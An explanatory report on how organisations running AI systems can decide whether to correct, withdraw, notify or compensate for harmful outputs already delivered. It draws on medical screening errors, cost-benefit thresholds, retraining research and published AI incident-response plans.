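# Deciding Whether to Remediate a Harmful AI Output Already Delivered

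## What remains to be decided after an output is delivered

Organisations that run AI systems sometimes learn, days, months or even years later, that a system gave someone a wrong or harmful output. They can change the system to prevent the mistake from recurring, but they also have to decide what to do about the outputs people have already received: correct them, withdraw them, tell the recipients, undo whatever followed, or leave things as they are. Research on AI offers little help with this decision. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined the responses to 1,060 AI incidents and noted that work on AI harm leans towards prevention and detection, with few methods for dealing with harm that has already happened. Medicine has a longer record of facing this decision, though with laboratory results and simple formulas rather than AI outputs.

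In one such case, the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, discovered in 2000 that its screening software, which used no AI, had miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for 154 pregnant women. The program combined blood-test results with each mother's age, weight and length of pregnancy, and the error was in the age, as the hospital's acting chief executive explained in The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*. One of the women, Jane Green, received odds of 1 in 1,320 in February. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks* gave her revised figure as 1 in 80. The error went unnoticed for four months, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, and during that time women at high risk and their doctors had only the reassuring results to rely on. Four women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two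 others decided late to have an abortion.

### The forward fix and retroactive remediation

Fixing the Sheffield software would protect women who had blood tests later, but it would not help the 154 who had already received their results.

In this report, the operator is the organisation that runs the system and can act on its past outputs, whether or not it built the model. The consumer is the person, organisation or program that received an output and may have relied on it. A delivered output is a prediction, text or action that has left the operator's control and reached its consumer. A forward fix is a change to the system that prevents future bad outputs but leaves past ones unchanged. Retroactive remediation is any step aimed at outputs already delivered.

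On the American kidney waiting list, correcting the formula for kidney function did not by itself correct the waiting times of patients already listed. The formula gives an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, and a transplant candidate can start to accumulate waiting time once it drops to 20 or below. Older versions took race into account and gave Black patients a higher figure, which made their kidneys look healthier and delayed the start of their waiting time. In 2021 a task force of the American Society of Nephrology recommended a race-neutral version. A transplant centre that switched had made its forward fix, but Black patients it had already listed could still have a start date based on the old formula, as the Organ Donation Alliance (2023) explained in a sample letter to patients. A separate policy to correct those dates took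 effect more than a year after the recommendation, on January 5, 2023. UNOS, which administers the American transplant network, gave programs until January 3, 2024 to review their lists (*Implementation notice*, 2023).

The gap can also be short. In October 2010 a hospital laboratory in Norwich found that someone had entered wrong information into its Down's syndrome screening system the year before. The Great Yarmouth Mercury (2010) reported that staff corrected the information as soon as they knew, but still had to recheck 2,247 past tests.

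Quality managers already make a similar distinction. The international standard ISO 9000:2015 uses "correction" for eliminating a detected fault and "corrective action" for eliminating its cause. ANSI's *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action* notes that the correction can come before, alongside or after the corrective action. These terms only partly fit delivered outputs, because reworking a product that never left the factory also counts as a correction.

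In AI the two decisions are easier to confuse, partly because people use the word "remediate" for both. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists steps that AI providers may need to take after a security incident: remediate or retrain models, isolate the servers that run them, revoke access, freeze fine-tuning, roll back to a model version known to be safe, and restrict what agents can do. All of these steps act on the system. That is reasonable when an attack may still be under way, so the list is weak evidence of what providers would do for past recipients. A scenario in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) is better evidence. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, has retrained a model that scores résumés, and strong applicants now score far too low. The possible responses include rolling back to the old model, tuning the current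 one, and deploying a new one. Any of these might be sensible, but none of the three would have the hiring team reconsider an applicant it has already turned away because of a bad score.

A delivered output may also need remediation when the model needs no fix. A language model may give one user a wrong answer by chance and answer the next hundred correctly. The operator may then find nothing to fix, even though the first user still has a wrong answer. When there is a forward fix, it does help with the look-back, the organised search through past outputs to find who was affected, because the operator can rerun old inputs on the repaired model and see which outputs change.

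### What the operator can do

The responses below run roughly in order of reach, from leaving the consumer alone to changing the consumer's situation.

1. Do nothing. A weather service leaves last Tuesday's wrong forecast where it is.
2. Record the error. A bank enters the fault and the wrong credit scores in its incident log and contacts nobody.
3. Mark or withdraw the output. A hospital flags a risk score in the patient's file as unreliable.
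4. Issue a corrected output. A laboratory replaces odds of 1 in 1,320 with odds of 1 in 80.
5. Notify consumers. A company with a tax chatbot writes to everyone who asked about a certain deduction and explains that the answer was wrong.
6. Reverse the decision or action that followed. One kidney patient received credit for four years of lost waiting time and had a transplant a few days later, according to the American Kidney Fund.
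7. Compensate. Xiao and colleagues cite a background-check company that provided $10.5 million in relief over inaccurate checks.

Issuing a corrected output and notifying the consumer are separate responses because a corrected figure can go unseen if nobody reopens the file. Operators often combine several responses. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard* (2011) for laboratory test reports requires a laboratory that detects an error to notify whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report promptly, and keep copies of both the original and corrected reports. The original is evidence of the information the doctor had been given when deciding.

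A corrected output does not by itself repair what followed from the wrong one. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) offers some evidence from an experiment in which clinical AI worked through patient cases in stages. After the AI's first error, the experimenters either simply rejected the answer or explained what was wrong with it. Across 150 such errors, the AI repaired the error by the next stage about a quarter of the time after a bare rejection and just under three-quarters of the time after an explanation. But only 56% of the explained corrections led to a full recovery, in which the error was gone and the next decision was both defensible and free of potentially unsafe elements. This was partly because the AI kept applying a correction after the evidence in the case had changed. These corrections were given to AI systems in a test, and a doctor reading an amended report might do better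 or worse.

### Who received the output

Whether to remediate depends largely on the type of consumer. Someone who read a chatbot's wrong answer may have believed it, ignored it or passed it on to a friend, and the operator cannot tell which. A corrected answer can help only if that person sees it and remembers what it replaces.

A professional who used the output to make a decision has usually left a record of it, such as a prescription or a loan refusal, and can judge whether the decision would have been different. But the consequences often fall on someone else, such as a patient who may never have seen the score that shaped the treatment. The operator therefore has to decide whether notifying the professional is enough, since the notice may not reach the person harmed.

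A program that acts automatically on an output can use a correction only in a format it can process, and it may have acted on the wrong output thousands of times before anyone checks. Jack Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, points out that even AI agents that only gather and process information can cause damage, because software and people downstream act on their findings. He borrows a partial remedy from databases. In an append-only log, where new entries never overwrite old ones, an operator can retract an error by publishing a corrected entry for other programs to pick up, but there is no equivalent for an email that the wrong person has already read.

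*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes what engineers call undeclared consumers, who use a system's output without its makers' knowledge. In an example from *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a marketing team quietly reuses a model meant for sorting customer-support requests by tone. The developers then change how the model breaks up text, and the marketing team's reports go wrong without anyone noticing. The update itself caused the bad outputs, and a forward fix could do the same, creating a need for remediation among consumers the operator does not know it has.

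An AI agent that keeps a memory between sessions can store a wrong output and act on it weeks later. Deleting the stored item may leave copies in summaries and other derived records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of these systems, found some means of rollback in only 27 of the 435 research papers it covered, though products may do better.

### Tracing outputs to their recipients

Apart from doing nothing and recording the error, nearly all of these responses require the operator to know which outputs were wrong and who has them. This requires a log linking each output to its recipient, and preferably also to the time, the input and the model version. A look-back can only cover the period for which records exist. In 2016, according to Pulse, British doctors' lists of patients with wrong scores from the heart-risk calculator QRISK2 went back only to October 2015, although the bug dated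 from 2009.

The details in the log also matter. To claim lost waiting time for a kidney patient, a transplant centre needed an old laboratory report showing the patient's creatinine, the blood measurement the formula uses, and a result above 20 that the race-neutral formula would lower to 20 or less. A centre that could identify the patient but not find the report could not submit a claim.

Many AI operators have an extra difficulty because they rent the model from another company. When businesses use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Some features store conversations until the customer deletes them. For customers with "zero data retention", OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*,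 2026). An error that took four months to surface, like the one in Sheffield, would be discovered about three months after the default logs had expired. Even intact logs may not name the patient or borrower affected, because OpenAI's customer is the business that built the product. In practice, the business has to keep its own log if it needs one.

A log that can be used to find every patient with a wrong score is also a list of patients and their scores, which someone might steal. OpenAI notes that for many organisations, letting a provider retain sensitive content conflicts with their security obligations or with commitments to the people they serve.

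### Deviation, severity, avoidable share and side harm

Once the operator has traced the bad outputs, it still has to judge how much each one matters, and the size of the mistake is a poor guide. Deviation is the distance between the output the system gave and the one it should have given. Severity is how bad the consequences of that deviation are or could be for those affected.

Suppose two hypothetical kidney patients each received an incorrect eGFR. The first patient's was reported as 105 but should have been 90. This 15-point error doesn't affect a transplant, since both figures are far above the cut-off of 20. The second patient's was reported as 22 but should have been 19. This 3-point error keeps the patient from starting to accrue waiting time for a transplant, perhaps for years. An operator who reviewed past errors from largest to smallest would reach the second patient last.

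*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) applies the same separation to AI classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Its method leaves benign errors alone and flips or flags potentially harmful ones. An operator doing a look-back would need to sort errors in a similar way, though the method was not built for that purpose.

Avoidable share is the fraction of the expected harm that remediation can still prevent or undo when the operator carries it out. If the expected harm is *H* and the avoidable share is *a*, remediation can spare people at most *a* × *H*. A woman in Sheffield who learned of the error a week after her blood test could still have had a further test in time. For a woman who learned of it after giving birth, the error was just as severe, but much less of the harm was still avoidable because she had lost the choice of a further test, and an apology or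 a payment could not restore it.

Side harm is new harm that the remediation itself causes, such as needless alarm or a mistaken reversal. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (2026) measured something close to it in AI models that combine several kinds of input and need correcting when one kind is missing. On a test of recognising people's activities from sensors, corrections turned a wrong decision right in 23.8% of samples and a right decision wrong in 6%. On a test of recognising emotions, the figures were 3% and 2.2%, so the net benefit was small. These corrections were made before delivery. A mistaken correction after delivery could do more damage, because a consumer may undo a sound decision in response.

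People can accept all of these distinctions and still disagree about what the operator should do. One view is that it should weigh the harm it can still avoid against the downsides of acting, including side harm, and remediate above some threshold of severity. Another is that it should leave delivered outputs alone and put its effort into the forward fix. The third is that it should tell everyone affected, regardless of how it weighs the harms and downsides, because they have a claim to know.

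## The case for weighing harm avoided against cost

Remediation takes staff time and money that could have been used to help someone else. Suppose an operator has six people who can trace outputs and phone recipients, and learns of two faults in the same week. One fault gave 40,000 shoppers a delivery date that was off by a day. The other gave 300 patients the wrong interval between doses of a medicine. If the six people treat all 40,300 recipients alike, some patients will hear too late. The case for weighing harm against cost is that an operator should put its effort where it prevents the most harm, and accept that some errors will stay uncorrected.

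Weighing harm avoided against cost can favour the more expensive option. In 2000 the American retailer Williams-Sonoma heard from two customers who could not turn off the gas on a small propane grill. Although nobody had been injured, the company used card records to contact nearly 1,000 buyers and offered each a $200 refund plus a $50 gift certificate (Spier, 2011, *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*). An explosion would be so much worse than a $250 expense that even a small chance of one could justify the offer.

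### The rule for one recipient

Take one person who has received a bad output. Let *p* be the probability that the output harms this person, and *L* the loss if it does, which expresses severity as a sum of money. The expected harm is *p* × *L*. With an avoidable share of *r*, remediation spares the person *p* × *r* × *L* on average. Against this stand the cost *c* of reaching and helping each recipient and the average side harm *h*. The operator should act when

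*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *h*.

Dividing both sides by *p* × *r* gives the severity threshold, the loss above which remediation is worthwhile:

*L*\* = (*c* + *h*) / (*p* × *r*).

The minimum loss that justifies remediation rises when contacting people becomes more expensive or disruptive, and falls when the harm becomes more likely or easier to prevent. If remediation can no longer prevent any of the harm (*r* = 0), no loss is large enough to justify it on these grounds.

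Some costs hardly depend on the number of recipients, such as searching the logs, checking the wording of a notice and setting up a telephone line. If these come to *F* and there are *n* recipients, each recipient's share is *F*/*n*, and the threshold becomes

*L*\* = (*c* + *h* + *F*/*n*) / (*p* × *r*).

The fixed cost *F* matters when the operator decides whether to start remediation. Once the operator has committed to paying *F*, it should ignore *F* when deciding whether to add another person to the list.

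The probability *p* is easy to get wrong. It should cover only harm that the output causes. If 5% of patients would have had a heart attack anyway, and a wrong risk score raises that to 6%, *p* is 1%.

The side harm *h* has to include the chance that the correction is itself wrong. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with a model that judged whether texts were positive or negative about the people and organisations they named. Of the model's 216 least confident predictions, 90 were wrong. Replacing all 216 with a second model's answers corrected 24 errors but introduced 59 new ones. Only one of four methods corrected more errors than it introduced, by 11 to 9. The test had no real recipients, but an operator that sends out corrections from an imperfect model would run the same risk.

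### A worked example

In this invented example, an operator finds 10,000 bad outputs, each sent to a different person. Each output has a 1% chance of causing a £2,000 loss, and a notice sent now would prevent 40% of the expected harm. Each notice costs £1.50 to send and causes £3 of side harm on average, mostly the time and worry of people who were never in danger. The fixed cost is £20,000.

The expected harm is 10,000 × 1% × £2,000, or £200,000. Notifying everyone avoids 40% of that, or £80,000, and costs 10,000 × £4.50 plus £20,000, or £65,000, so the operator should notify. The severity threshold, meaning the loss per case at which notifying breaks even, is £1,625, which is below the £2,000 at stake.

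A week later, some recipients have already acted on the output, and *r* has dropped to 25%. Notifying everyone would now avoid only £50,000 of harm and still cost £65,000, so it is no longer worth the cost. The threshold has risen to £2,600.

But the logs may show that some people are at much higher risk than others. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 people have a 4% chance of being harmed. Notifying only them, a week late, would avoid £40,000 of harm and cost £29,000, so it would still be worth doing.

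| Who is notified, and when | Harm avoided | Cost, with side harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, at once | £80,000 | £65,000 | £15,000 |
| The 2,000 at higher risk, at once | £64,000 | £29,000 | £35,000 |
| All 10,000, a week later | £50,000 | £65,000 | −£15,000 |
| The 2,000 at higher risk, a week later | £40,000 | £29,000 | £11,000 |

Each day of delay reduces the harm that can still be avoided by more than £4,000. If the decline is steady, then after three and a half days notifying everyone costs more than the harm it would avoid.

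Notifying only the 2,000 people at higher risk would have been better from the start. They account for 80 of the 100 harms the operator should expect. The other 8,000 each have a 0.25% chance of harm, so an immediate notice prevents £2 of harm per person on average but costs £4.50. Including them lowers the net benefit by £20,000. An operator that compared only notifying everyone with notifying nobody would notify everyone and miss the better option. But if the operator leaves out the 8,000, about 20 of them will suffer the loss without ever being notified, and people who think everyone affected has a claim to know will not accept that.

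Real operators will have only rough figures. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, recommends doubling and halving each cost assumption to see whether the decision changes. In the example, either halving the loss or doubling the side harm would make notifying all 10,000 at once a mistake. Notifying the 2,000 at once is still worthwhile if any one figure is doubled or halved, so the operator could act on rough figures.

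### Investigating before deciding

An investigation is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, works this out for a manufacturer that suspects a product is dangerous. If the manufacturer would otherwise recall the product, investigating might show that it is safe, which would keep a useful product on sale. If the manufacturer would otherwise do nothing, investigating might reveal a danger it would have missed. In both cases, it should investigate only if the investigation costs less than the benefit of that discovery multiplied by its probability.

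An operator can make the same calculation. Suppose the one in the example thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.3% or 3%. Notifying all 10,000 at once would avoid £24,000 of harm in the first case and £240,000 in the second, or £132,000 on average. After subtracting the £65,000 cost, the expected net benefit is £67,000, so the operator should notify if it has to decide now. The uncertainty strengthens the case for acting because the average of 0.3% and 3% is 1.65%, higher than the 1% in the original example.

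But if *p* is 0.3%, the operator will have spent £41,000 more than the notices were worth. Learning *p* before sending the notices would avoid that loss half the time, so an instant and perfectly reliable answer would be worth up to £20,500.

Waiting a week for an answer is worse than notifying everyone at once, even if the investigation is free. By then *r* is 25%, and notifying everyone has a net benefit of £85,000 if *p* is 3%. If *p* is 0.3%, the operator sends nothing and the net benefit is zero. The average is £42,500, which is £24,500 less than the net benefit of notifying at once. If *r* falls steadily, a free investigation is worthwhile only if it takes less than about three days.

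The operator should therefore look for a quick, rough answer. Notifying everyone at once breaks even when *p* is about 0.8%, so the operator only has to learn whether *p* is above or below that. Calling 200 recipients would reveal about six harmed people if *p* is 3%, and probably none or one if *p* is 0.3%, provided the harm has had time to show. The operator could also notify recipients it already knows are at high risk while it investigates the rest. A slower investigation makes sense when the avoidable share is stable, for example when the error is in a file nobody will open until next year.

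Sometimes the operator can skip the investigation. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026), a paper on replacing the structure of a forecasting model, applies a simple screening test before the full cost comparison. If a change costs more than the largest loss it could plausibly avoid, no further evidence will justify it. By the same logic, if each notice costs £4.50 and the error could cost each person at most £2, the operator need not investigate.

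Merck faced a non-AI version of this choice with its painkiller Vioxx. According to Ben-Shahar, tentative studies began to suggest a cardiovascular risk within a couple of years of the drug's launch in 1999. Merck kept selling it, with updated warning labels, until a new study substantiated the risk in September 2004. Better evidence was valuable, but doctors were prescribing the drug to millions of patients in the meantime.

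### Research on when to retrain a model

The closest formal work on AI asks when an operator should retrain a model whose performance is getting worse. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, reduce the problem to a cost ratio,

α = *c* / (*e* × *N*),

where *c* is here the cost of retraining once, *e* the cost of an error and *N* the number of predictions in each period. If retraining costs £5,000, an error costs £2 and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month, α is 0.25. Retraining then pays if the reductions in the monthly error rate add up to more than 25 percentage points, for instance five points a month for six months.

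The operator doesn't know future error rates, so the method forecasts them from the performance of past models. It then estimates a range of total costs for retraining now and another for keeping the current model. It compares the two ranges at the 95th percentile, a cost the operator would exceed one time in twenty, and retrains if that figure is lower for retraining. Of the methods Regol and colleagues tested, this one had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity-price data, it retrained 2.5 times on average when α was 0.1 and almost never when α was 0.9.

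They also prove that the best schedule retrains at most *T* − √(α/*d*) times, where *T* is the number of periods ahead and *d* is the most that training on one more period's data can change the error rate. This limit can settle the question early. If α is 0.25, *T* is 12 months and *d* is 0.2 percentage points, the limit is below one, so the operator should not retrain at all.

Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, consider whether researchers who use a model's predictions as data should retain the model, recalibrate its results with a small new sample, or refit it from scratch. An option scores lower the greater its expected error and two kinds of uncertainty: risk, which is the ordinary scatter in results, and ambiguity, which is uncertainty about how far the model has decayed. The rule is to treat refitting and recalibrating as two investments,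 work out the ideal split of the budget between them, and pick the one with the larger share. Researchers retain the old model only if both alternatives would do worse.

They tried this on electricity demand in New South Wales, which joined its grid to neighbouring Victoria's in 1997. The rule favoured recalibrating before the change and refitting after it. They then used all three options to predict a data centre's one-month bill of $33.3 million. Refitting was off by about $411,000, recalibrating by $837,000 and retaining by $1.26 million.

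Their idea of ambiguity is useful when *p* is uncertain. If *p* could be 0.3% or 3%, doing nothing in the worked example leaves expected harm of either £60,000 or £600,000. If the operator notifies everyone at once, the remaining expected harm plus the cost of the notices comes to £101,000 or £425,000. Notifying narrows the range, which gives an operator that dislikes ambiguity an extra reason to do it.

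Other papers solve for a probability instead of a loss. Katz's rule is to retrain when the probability that conditions have changed exceeds the cost of retraining needlessly divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) divides the first cost by the sum of the two, because it counts the first cost only when retraining turns out to be unnecessary. This gives a slightly lower threshold. Remediation is closer to Katz's version, because the operator pays for a notice whether or not the recipient would have been harmed. Excluding the fixed cost, the break-even probability for one recipient in the worked example is £4.50 divided by £800, or about 0.56%.

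All of this covers only the forward fix. In Regol and colleagues' formula, retraining in April can reduce the errors made in May but can't change those made in March, so the March errors don't affect the decision. In effect, the formula sets *r* to zero for every delivered output. Hoffman and colleagues also judge their options only by how well each would serve future estimates.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator continue, retrain, alert a human or roll back, and assigns a cost to every action except continuing. Wrong predictions already made count against the operator's score, but none of the four actions can change them.

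Spier's model of product recalls is closer to retroactive remediation. A manufacturer learns how dangerous a product is after people have bought it, and can pay a fixed cost to contact them and offer to buy it back. Contacting them is worthwhile only when the danger exceeds a threshold. Buyers who value the product highly enough may keep it. Someone who has received a prediction can't return it, but can stop relying on it.

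### Who pays and who is harmed

The rule gives a pound of harm to a recipient the same weight as a pound spent by the operator, which a self-interested operator would not do. Suppose only a fifth of the avoidable harm in the worked example would come back to the operator, through claims and lost customers. Immediately notifying the 2,000 people at higher risk would then save the operator £12,800 but cost it £23,000, not counting side harm, which falls on the recipients. The operator would therefore stay silent, even though this notice has the largest net benefit of the four options in the table.

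Liability alone may not make an operator remediate often enough. In Spier's model, a manufacturer with no liability never warns anyone, and one that must pay for every injury still contacts buyers too rarely because it ignores the benefit to people who would be glad to sell the product back. Ben-Shahar adds that a recall can attract lawsuits that nobody would otherwise have filed. Bayer faced no suits over its cholesterol drug Baycol before recalling it, and close to 15,000 within a year afterward. In Ben-Shahar's model, a manufacturer that expects this recalls too rarely and too late, and does too little research into the danger. These are theoretical results about physical products, but an AI operator has the same reason to hesitate before writing to thousands of people to admit an error.

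A defender of weighing can answer that the problem is whose costs the operator counts. Spier would hold a firm liable for failing to give a warning that was worth its cost, so the firm would have a duty to warn whenever the comparison favored it. Spier admits that this demands a lot of the courts, which would have to know the risks, the cost of reaching people and how much buyers value the product.

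The operator should not count compensation in *c*, because compensation moves a loss from the recipient to the operator without increasing it. Anyone judging the operator afterwards should use the avoidable share at the time it learned of the error. Otherwise the operator could wait a week, as in the worked example, and then cite its own delay as the reason for saying nothing.

This answer works better for an honest operator than for a reluctant one, which can still choose a low *p* that outsiders cannot check. In Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary of research by Regol and colleagues, the practitioner sets the cost ratio. That is reasonable when the company bears most of the losses from a bad model, but in remediation the practitioner would often be deciding how much someone else's loss counts.

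### Losses with no agreed price

Some of the women in Sheffield lost a choice about their pregnancy. Nobody can put a value in pounds on that choice, so the rule might seem not to apply to them.

But the operator only needs to judge whether the loss is above the threshold, not put an exact price on it. Suppose a woman's true odds were 1 in 80 and she could still have a further test. If telephoning her cost £100, including side harm, and could avoid the whole loss, the threshold would be £8,000. People who disagree widely about the value of that choice could still agree that it is worth more than £8,000.

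The threshold is less helpful when the side harm has no agreed price either. A call like that would alarm many women whose babies did not have the condition, and £100 might be far too low. Katz accepts a similar limit in retraining, where the effects of a bad model may be diffuse or contested. Writing the costs down helps people see which assumption they disagree about, but won't settle it.

Some evidence suggests that rough cost estimates can be good enough. When Regol and colleagues gave their method the wrong cost ratio on one dataset, the ratio had to be far off before total costs rose by more than 1%. Overstating the cost of retraining hurt the method more than understating it. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a company that wrongly decides not to retrain can reconsider next month, whereas *r* may have fallen to zero by the time an operator reconsiders a decision not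 to notify.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose a pricing model overcharges five million customers by 50p each, and a letter to one customer costs £4.50, including any harm the letter itself causes. Each customer's loss is far below the cost of a letter, but together they have lost £2.5 million. An operator that looked at one customer at a time might conclude that the error was trivial.

The cost of sending letters adds up along with the losses. Writing to everyone would cost £22.5 million to return £2.5 million, so the total loss does not by itself justify the letters, but it can justify finding a cheaper response. If crediting each account automatically costs 2p, the operator can return all the money for £100,000 plus the cost of setting up the credits.

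A different problem arises when many small errors affect the same person. If each error causes £1 of avoidable harm and a letter costs £4.50, an operator that considers the errors separately will never send a letter. After five errors, one letter covering all of them would be worth sending.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) describes two rules for a similar decision, when to retrain an outdated model. One retrains when the model's current cost crosses a threshold, and the other when a running total of that cost does. Regol and colleagues tested both, and the rules' overall costs were within 2% of each other on all seven datasets. A running total may matter more in remediation, where the same few people can receive the harmful outputs every time. The operator would have to keep a total for each recipient across faults and model versions,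 which an incident log organised by fault would not show.

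## The case for leaving delivered outputs alone

An operator that weighs the harm of an error against the work of correcting it will leave some errors uncorrected. A stronger view is that the operator should normally leave an output alone once it has reached its consumer, and focus on preventing the same error in future outputs. Many published plans for AI incidents already follow this approach, with little explanation.

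### What incident plans assume

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, considered what developers should do if a model already in public use turned out to be dangerous. They found very little public work on the question and proposed five kinds of response:

- User restrictions: block certain people or groups, or admit only an approved list.
- Access limits: cap the number of prompts, users or applications.
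- Capability restrictions: filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, or train a dangerous skill out of it.
- Use restrictions: ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web and operating other software.
- Shutdown: take the model off the market, cut its power or destroy it.

Each of these changes what the model can do next, but none affects answers that people already have. That suits the catastrophic risks O'Brien and colleagues had in mind, such as a model that helps people design pathogens, where blocking the next output could save many lives. They saw little hope of dealing with outputs already delivered. They wrote that the potential damage is done once the text has reached a user, and that containment has failed if the user has circulated it widely.

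Their follow-up stage does include contacting customers, starting with those whose work is safety-critical, and considering refunds. But the messages they describe explain the problem and the options for replacing the model. In one hypothetical case, a model gives irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests, rising to 30% over the next hour. Only about a tenth of those answers go directly to a person, and the rest feed automated processes. The developer shuts the model down, emails the affected customers and shares the details with other developers, but nobody helps the customers find out what their programs did with the wrong answers.

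Later guidance adds a little. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) tells responders to identify affected users early and communicate with them during recovery. It also tells them to delete or relabel malicious records in an AI agent's memory so that the agent doesn't reuse them. But the only output-level remediations it lists are filtering and content moderation. A team following it would know which users were affected but have no instructions about the answers those users had already received.

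Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets out three stages: contain the problem within an hour, extend the protections to related cases within a day, and fix the source over the following days or weeks. None deals with outputs already delivered, although Microsoft warns that a faulty safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) similarly concentrates on observing how a system behaves and isolating the faulty parts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares AI incidents to product recalls, which cover products already sold, but the technical response it describes is to isolate, roll back and patch the system.

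*AIR* (2026) comes closer to retroactive remediation. It builds containment and recovery into an AI agent's running loop, so the agent can mitigate an incident's effects as well as prevent a repeat. This would help most when the agent notices the problem while it is still working, and less when someone discovers it months later.

The clearest exception is Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, which the state's data governance office wrote for public agencies. If AI generates inaccurate personal information that affects decisions, the agency must notify the people concerned within 48 hours. Within ten business days it should correct the information and, if necessary, reverse the decisions. In one scenario, a fraud-detection system flags 50 legitimate benefit applications. The agency stops acting automatically on the scores, reviews the applications by hand, and tells the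 applicants about the delay and the correction. Because the notification rule concerns personal information, it would not clearly apply if an agency's chatbot gave people the wrong deadline for claiming a benefit.

Official US guidance may change. In *AI Incident Management*, slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and proposed separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, including cases where a model makes things up or encourages a user's delusions. The proposed scope is harm "particularly to national security and public safety", which might leave out most everyday wrong answers.

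Several of these plans deal mainly with attacks or with harm still in progress, so their omissions are weak evidence that operators should leave past outputs alone, and the case for doing so needs other arguments.

### Outputs that have expired or had no effect

Suppose an AI system forecasts a building's electricity demand an hour ahead so that control software can adjust the heating. Once the hour has passed, the software has the actual meter reading and discards the forecast, so correcting it later would help nobody.

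Some outputs never have an effect. An AI tool might draft replies for a shop's customer-service staff and record which drafts they send. If an employee deleted a faulty draft, no customer received it.

Both arguments are sound when the operator knows how people and programs used the output, but weaker when it is guessing. A log that shows no use is good evidence only if the log would have recorded any use. The building's owner may have saved the forecasts and used them to decide whether to buy a battery. A doctor may have read an AI summary, clicked on nothing and remembered it the next day.

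### Harm that is already complete

An AI travel assistant tells a customer that she needs no visa, and the airline refuses to let her board. By the time the operator learns of the error, she has missed her trip and knows why, so a corrected answer would not undo the loss.

But other customers who got the same wrong answer may not fly until next month, so the operator has to apply the argument to each recipient separately. Even for the first customer, the argument rules out a corrected answer but not every remedy, since she could still receive a refund.

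The case for leaving a delivered output alone is stronger when the output contains dangerous instructions that the recipient wanted. Someone who asked for help with a weapon will not give up the answer because the operator calls it a mistake, and a message might even confirm that the instructions work. The operator could reasonably leave that recipient alone, but it would still have a reason to tell someone else. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers immediately alert the relevant government bodies.

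### Recipients the operator cannot trace

A wellbeing chatbot might not store conversations because its users discuss addiction, abuse and illness. If the operator later learns that the chatbot gave some users bad advice about stopping a medicine, the operator cannot tell which ones. Storing every conversation would make it possible to identify them, but it would also create a record of sensitive information that someone might want to steal.

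In a post on its security blog, Microsoft notes that privacy measures such as minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs make it harder to establish what a user saw. It advises organisations to decide how to balance privacy against the needs of an investigation before an incident occurs. The Coalition for Secure AI sees reason to keep the original outputs because a model will not generally produce the same output twice, even from the same input, so investigators cannot reliably recreate a lost one. It also recommends privacy controls on logged prompts and accepts that limited resources may restrict how much an operator can keep.

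An operator that cannot trace the people who received bad advice from its chatbot can sometimes still reach them, for example by showing a notice to everyone who opens the chatbot over the next month. Most people who saw the notice would never have received the advice, and some who did receive it would have stopped using the chatbot, so the notice would be a poor response to a small mistake. It could be worth the trouble for dangerous advice about a medicine. Missing logs are a good reason to do nothing only when a general notice would also be useless or too disruptive.

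### Corrections that crowd out or introduce errors

Suppose an AI note-taker misspells names in hundreds of meeting summaries a week. If its operator emailed a correction every time, customers might start deleting the emails unread. They could then miss a correction to a serious error, such as a summary saying the board had rejected a contract it had approved.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar problem among an operator's own staff. If a monitoring system raises the alarm too easily, the people watching it begin to assume that each alert is false. To prevent this, O'Brien and colleagues propose a range of alerts, from gentle ones that staff can easily dismiss to "code red". Recipients may behave differently from staff, but an operator can grade its corrections in the same way. The note-taker's operator could correct the spellings in the stored summaries without emailing anyone, and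 write only when a summary misreports a decision. The danger of too many notices is therefore a reason to send fewer, and the operator can still correct the text. The operator does have to review the errors first to know which are minor.

A correction can also be wrong. *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (2026) tested a method that adjusts a forecast using similar periods from the past, and some adjustments did harm. The researchers traced these failures to operating conditions the method had not seen before and to past periods with a similar pattern but a very different level of demand. Unusual conditions may also be where the original model went wrong, so corrections could be least reliable for the outputs that most need them.

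Suppose a newer model retranscribes 5,000 recorded interviews, and its transcripts differ from the originals in 900 places. Replacing all 900 passages automatically would be reckless if nobody had checked which version was right. But the operator could mark the passages as doubtful and suggest listening to the recordings, without claiming to know what the speakers said. The risk of a mistaken correction is a reason not to replace the original. It is a weaker reason not to withdraw or flag it, although flags on accurate passages would waste people's time.

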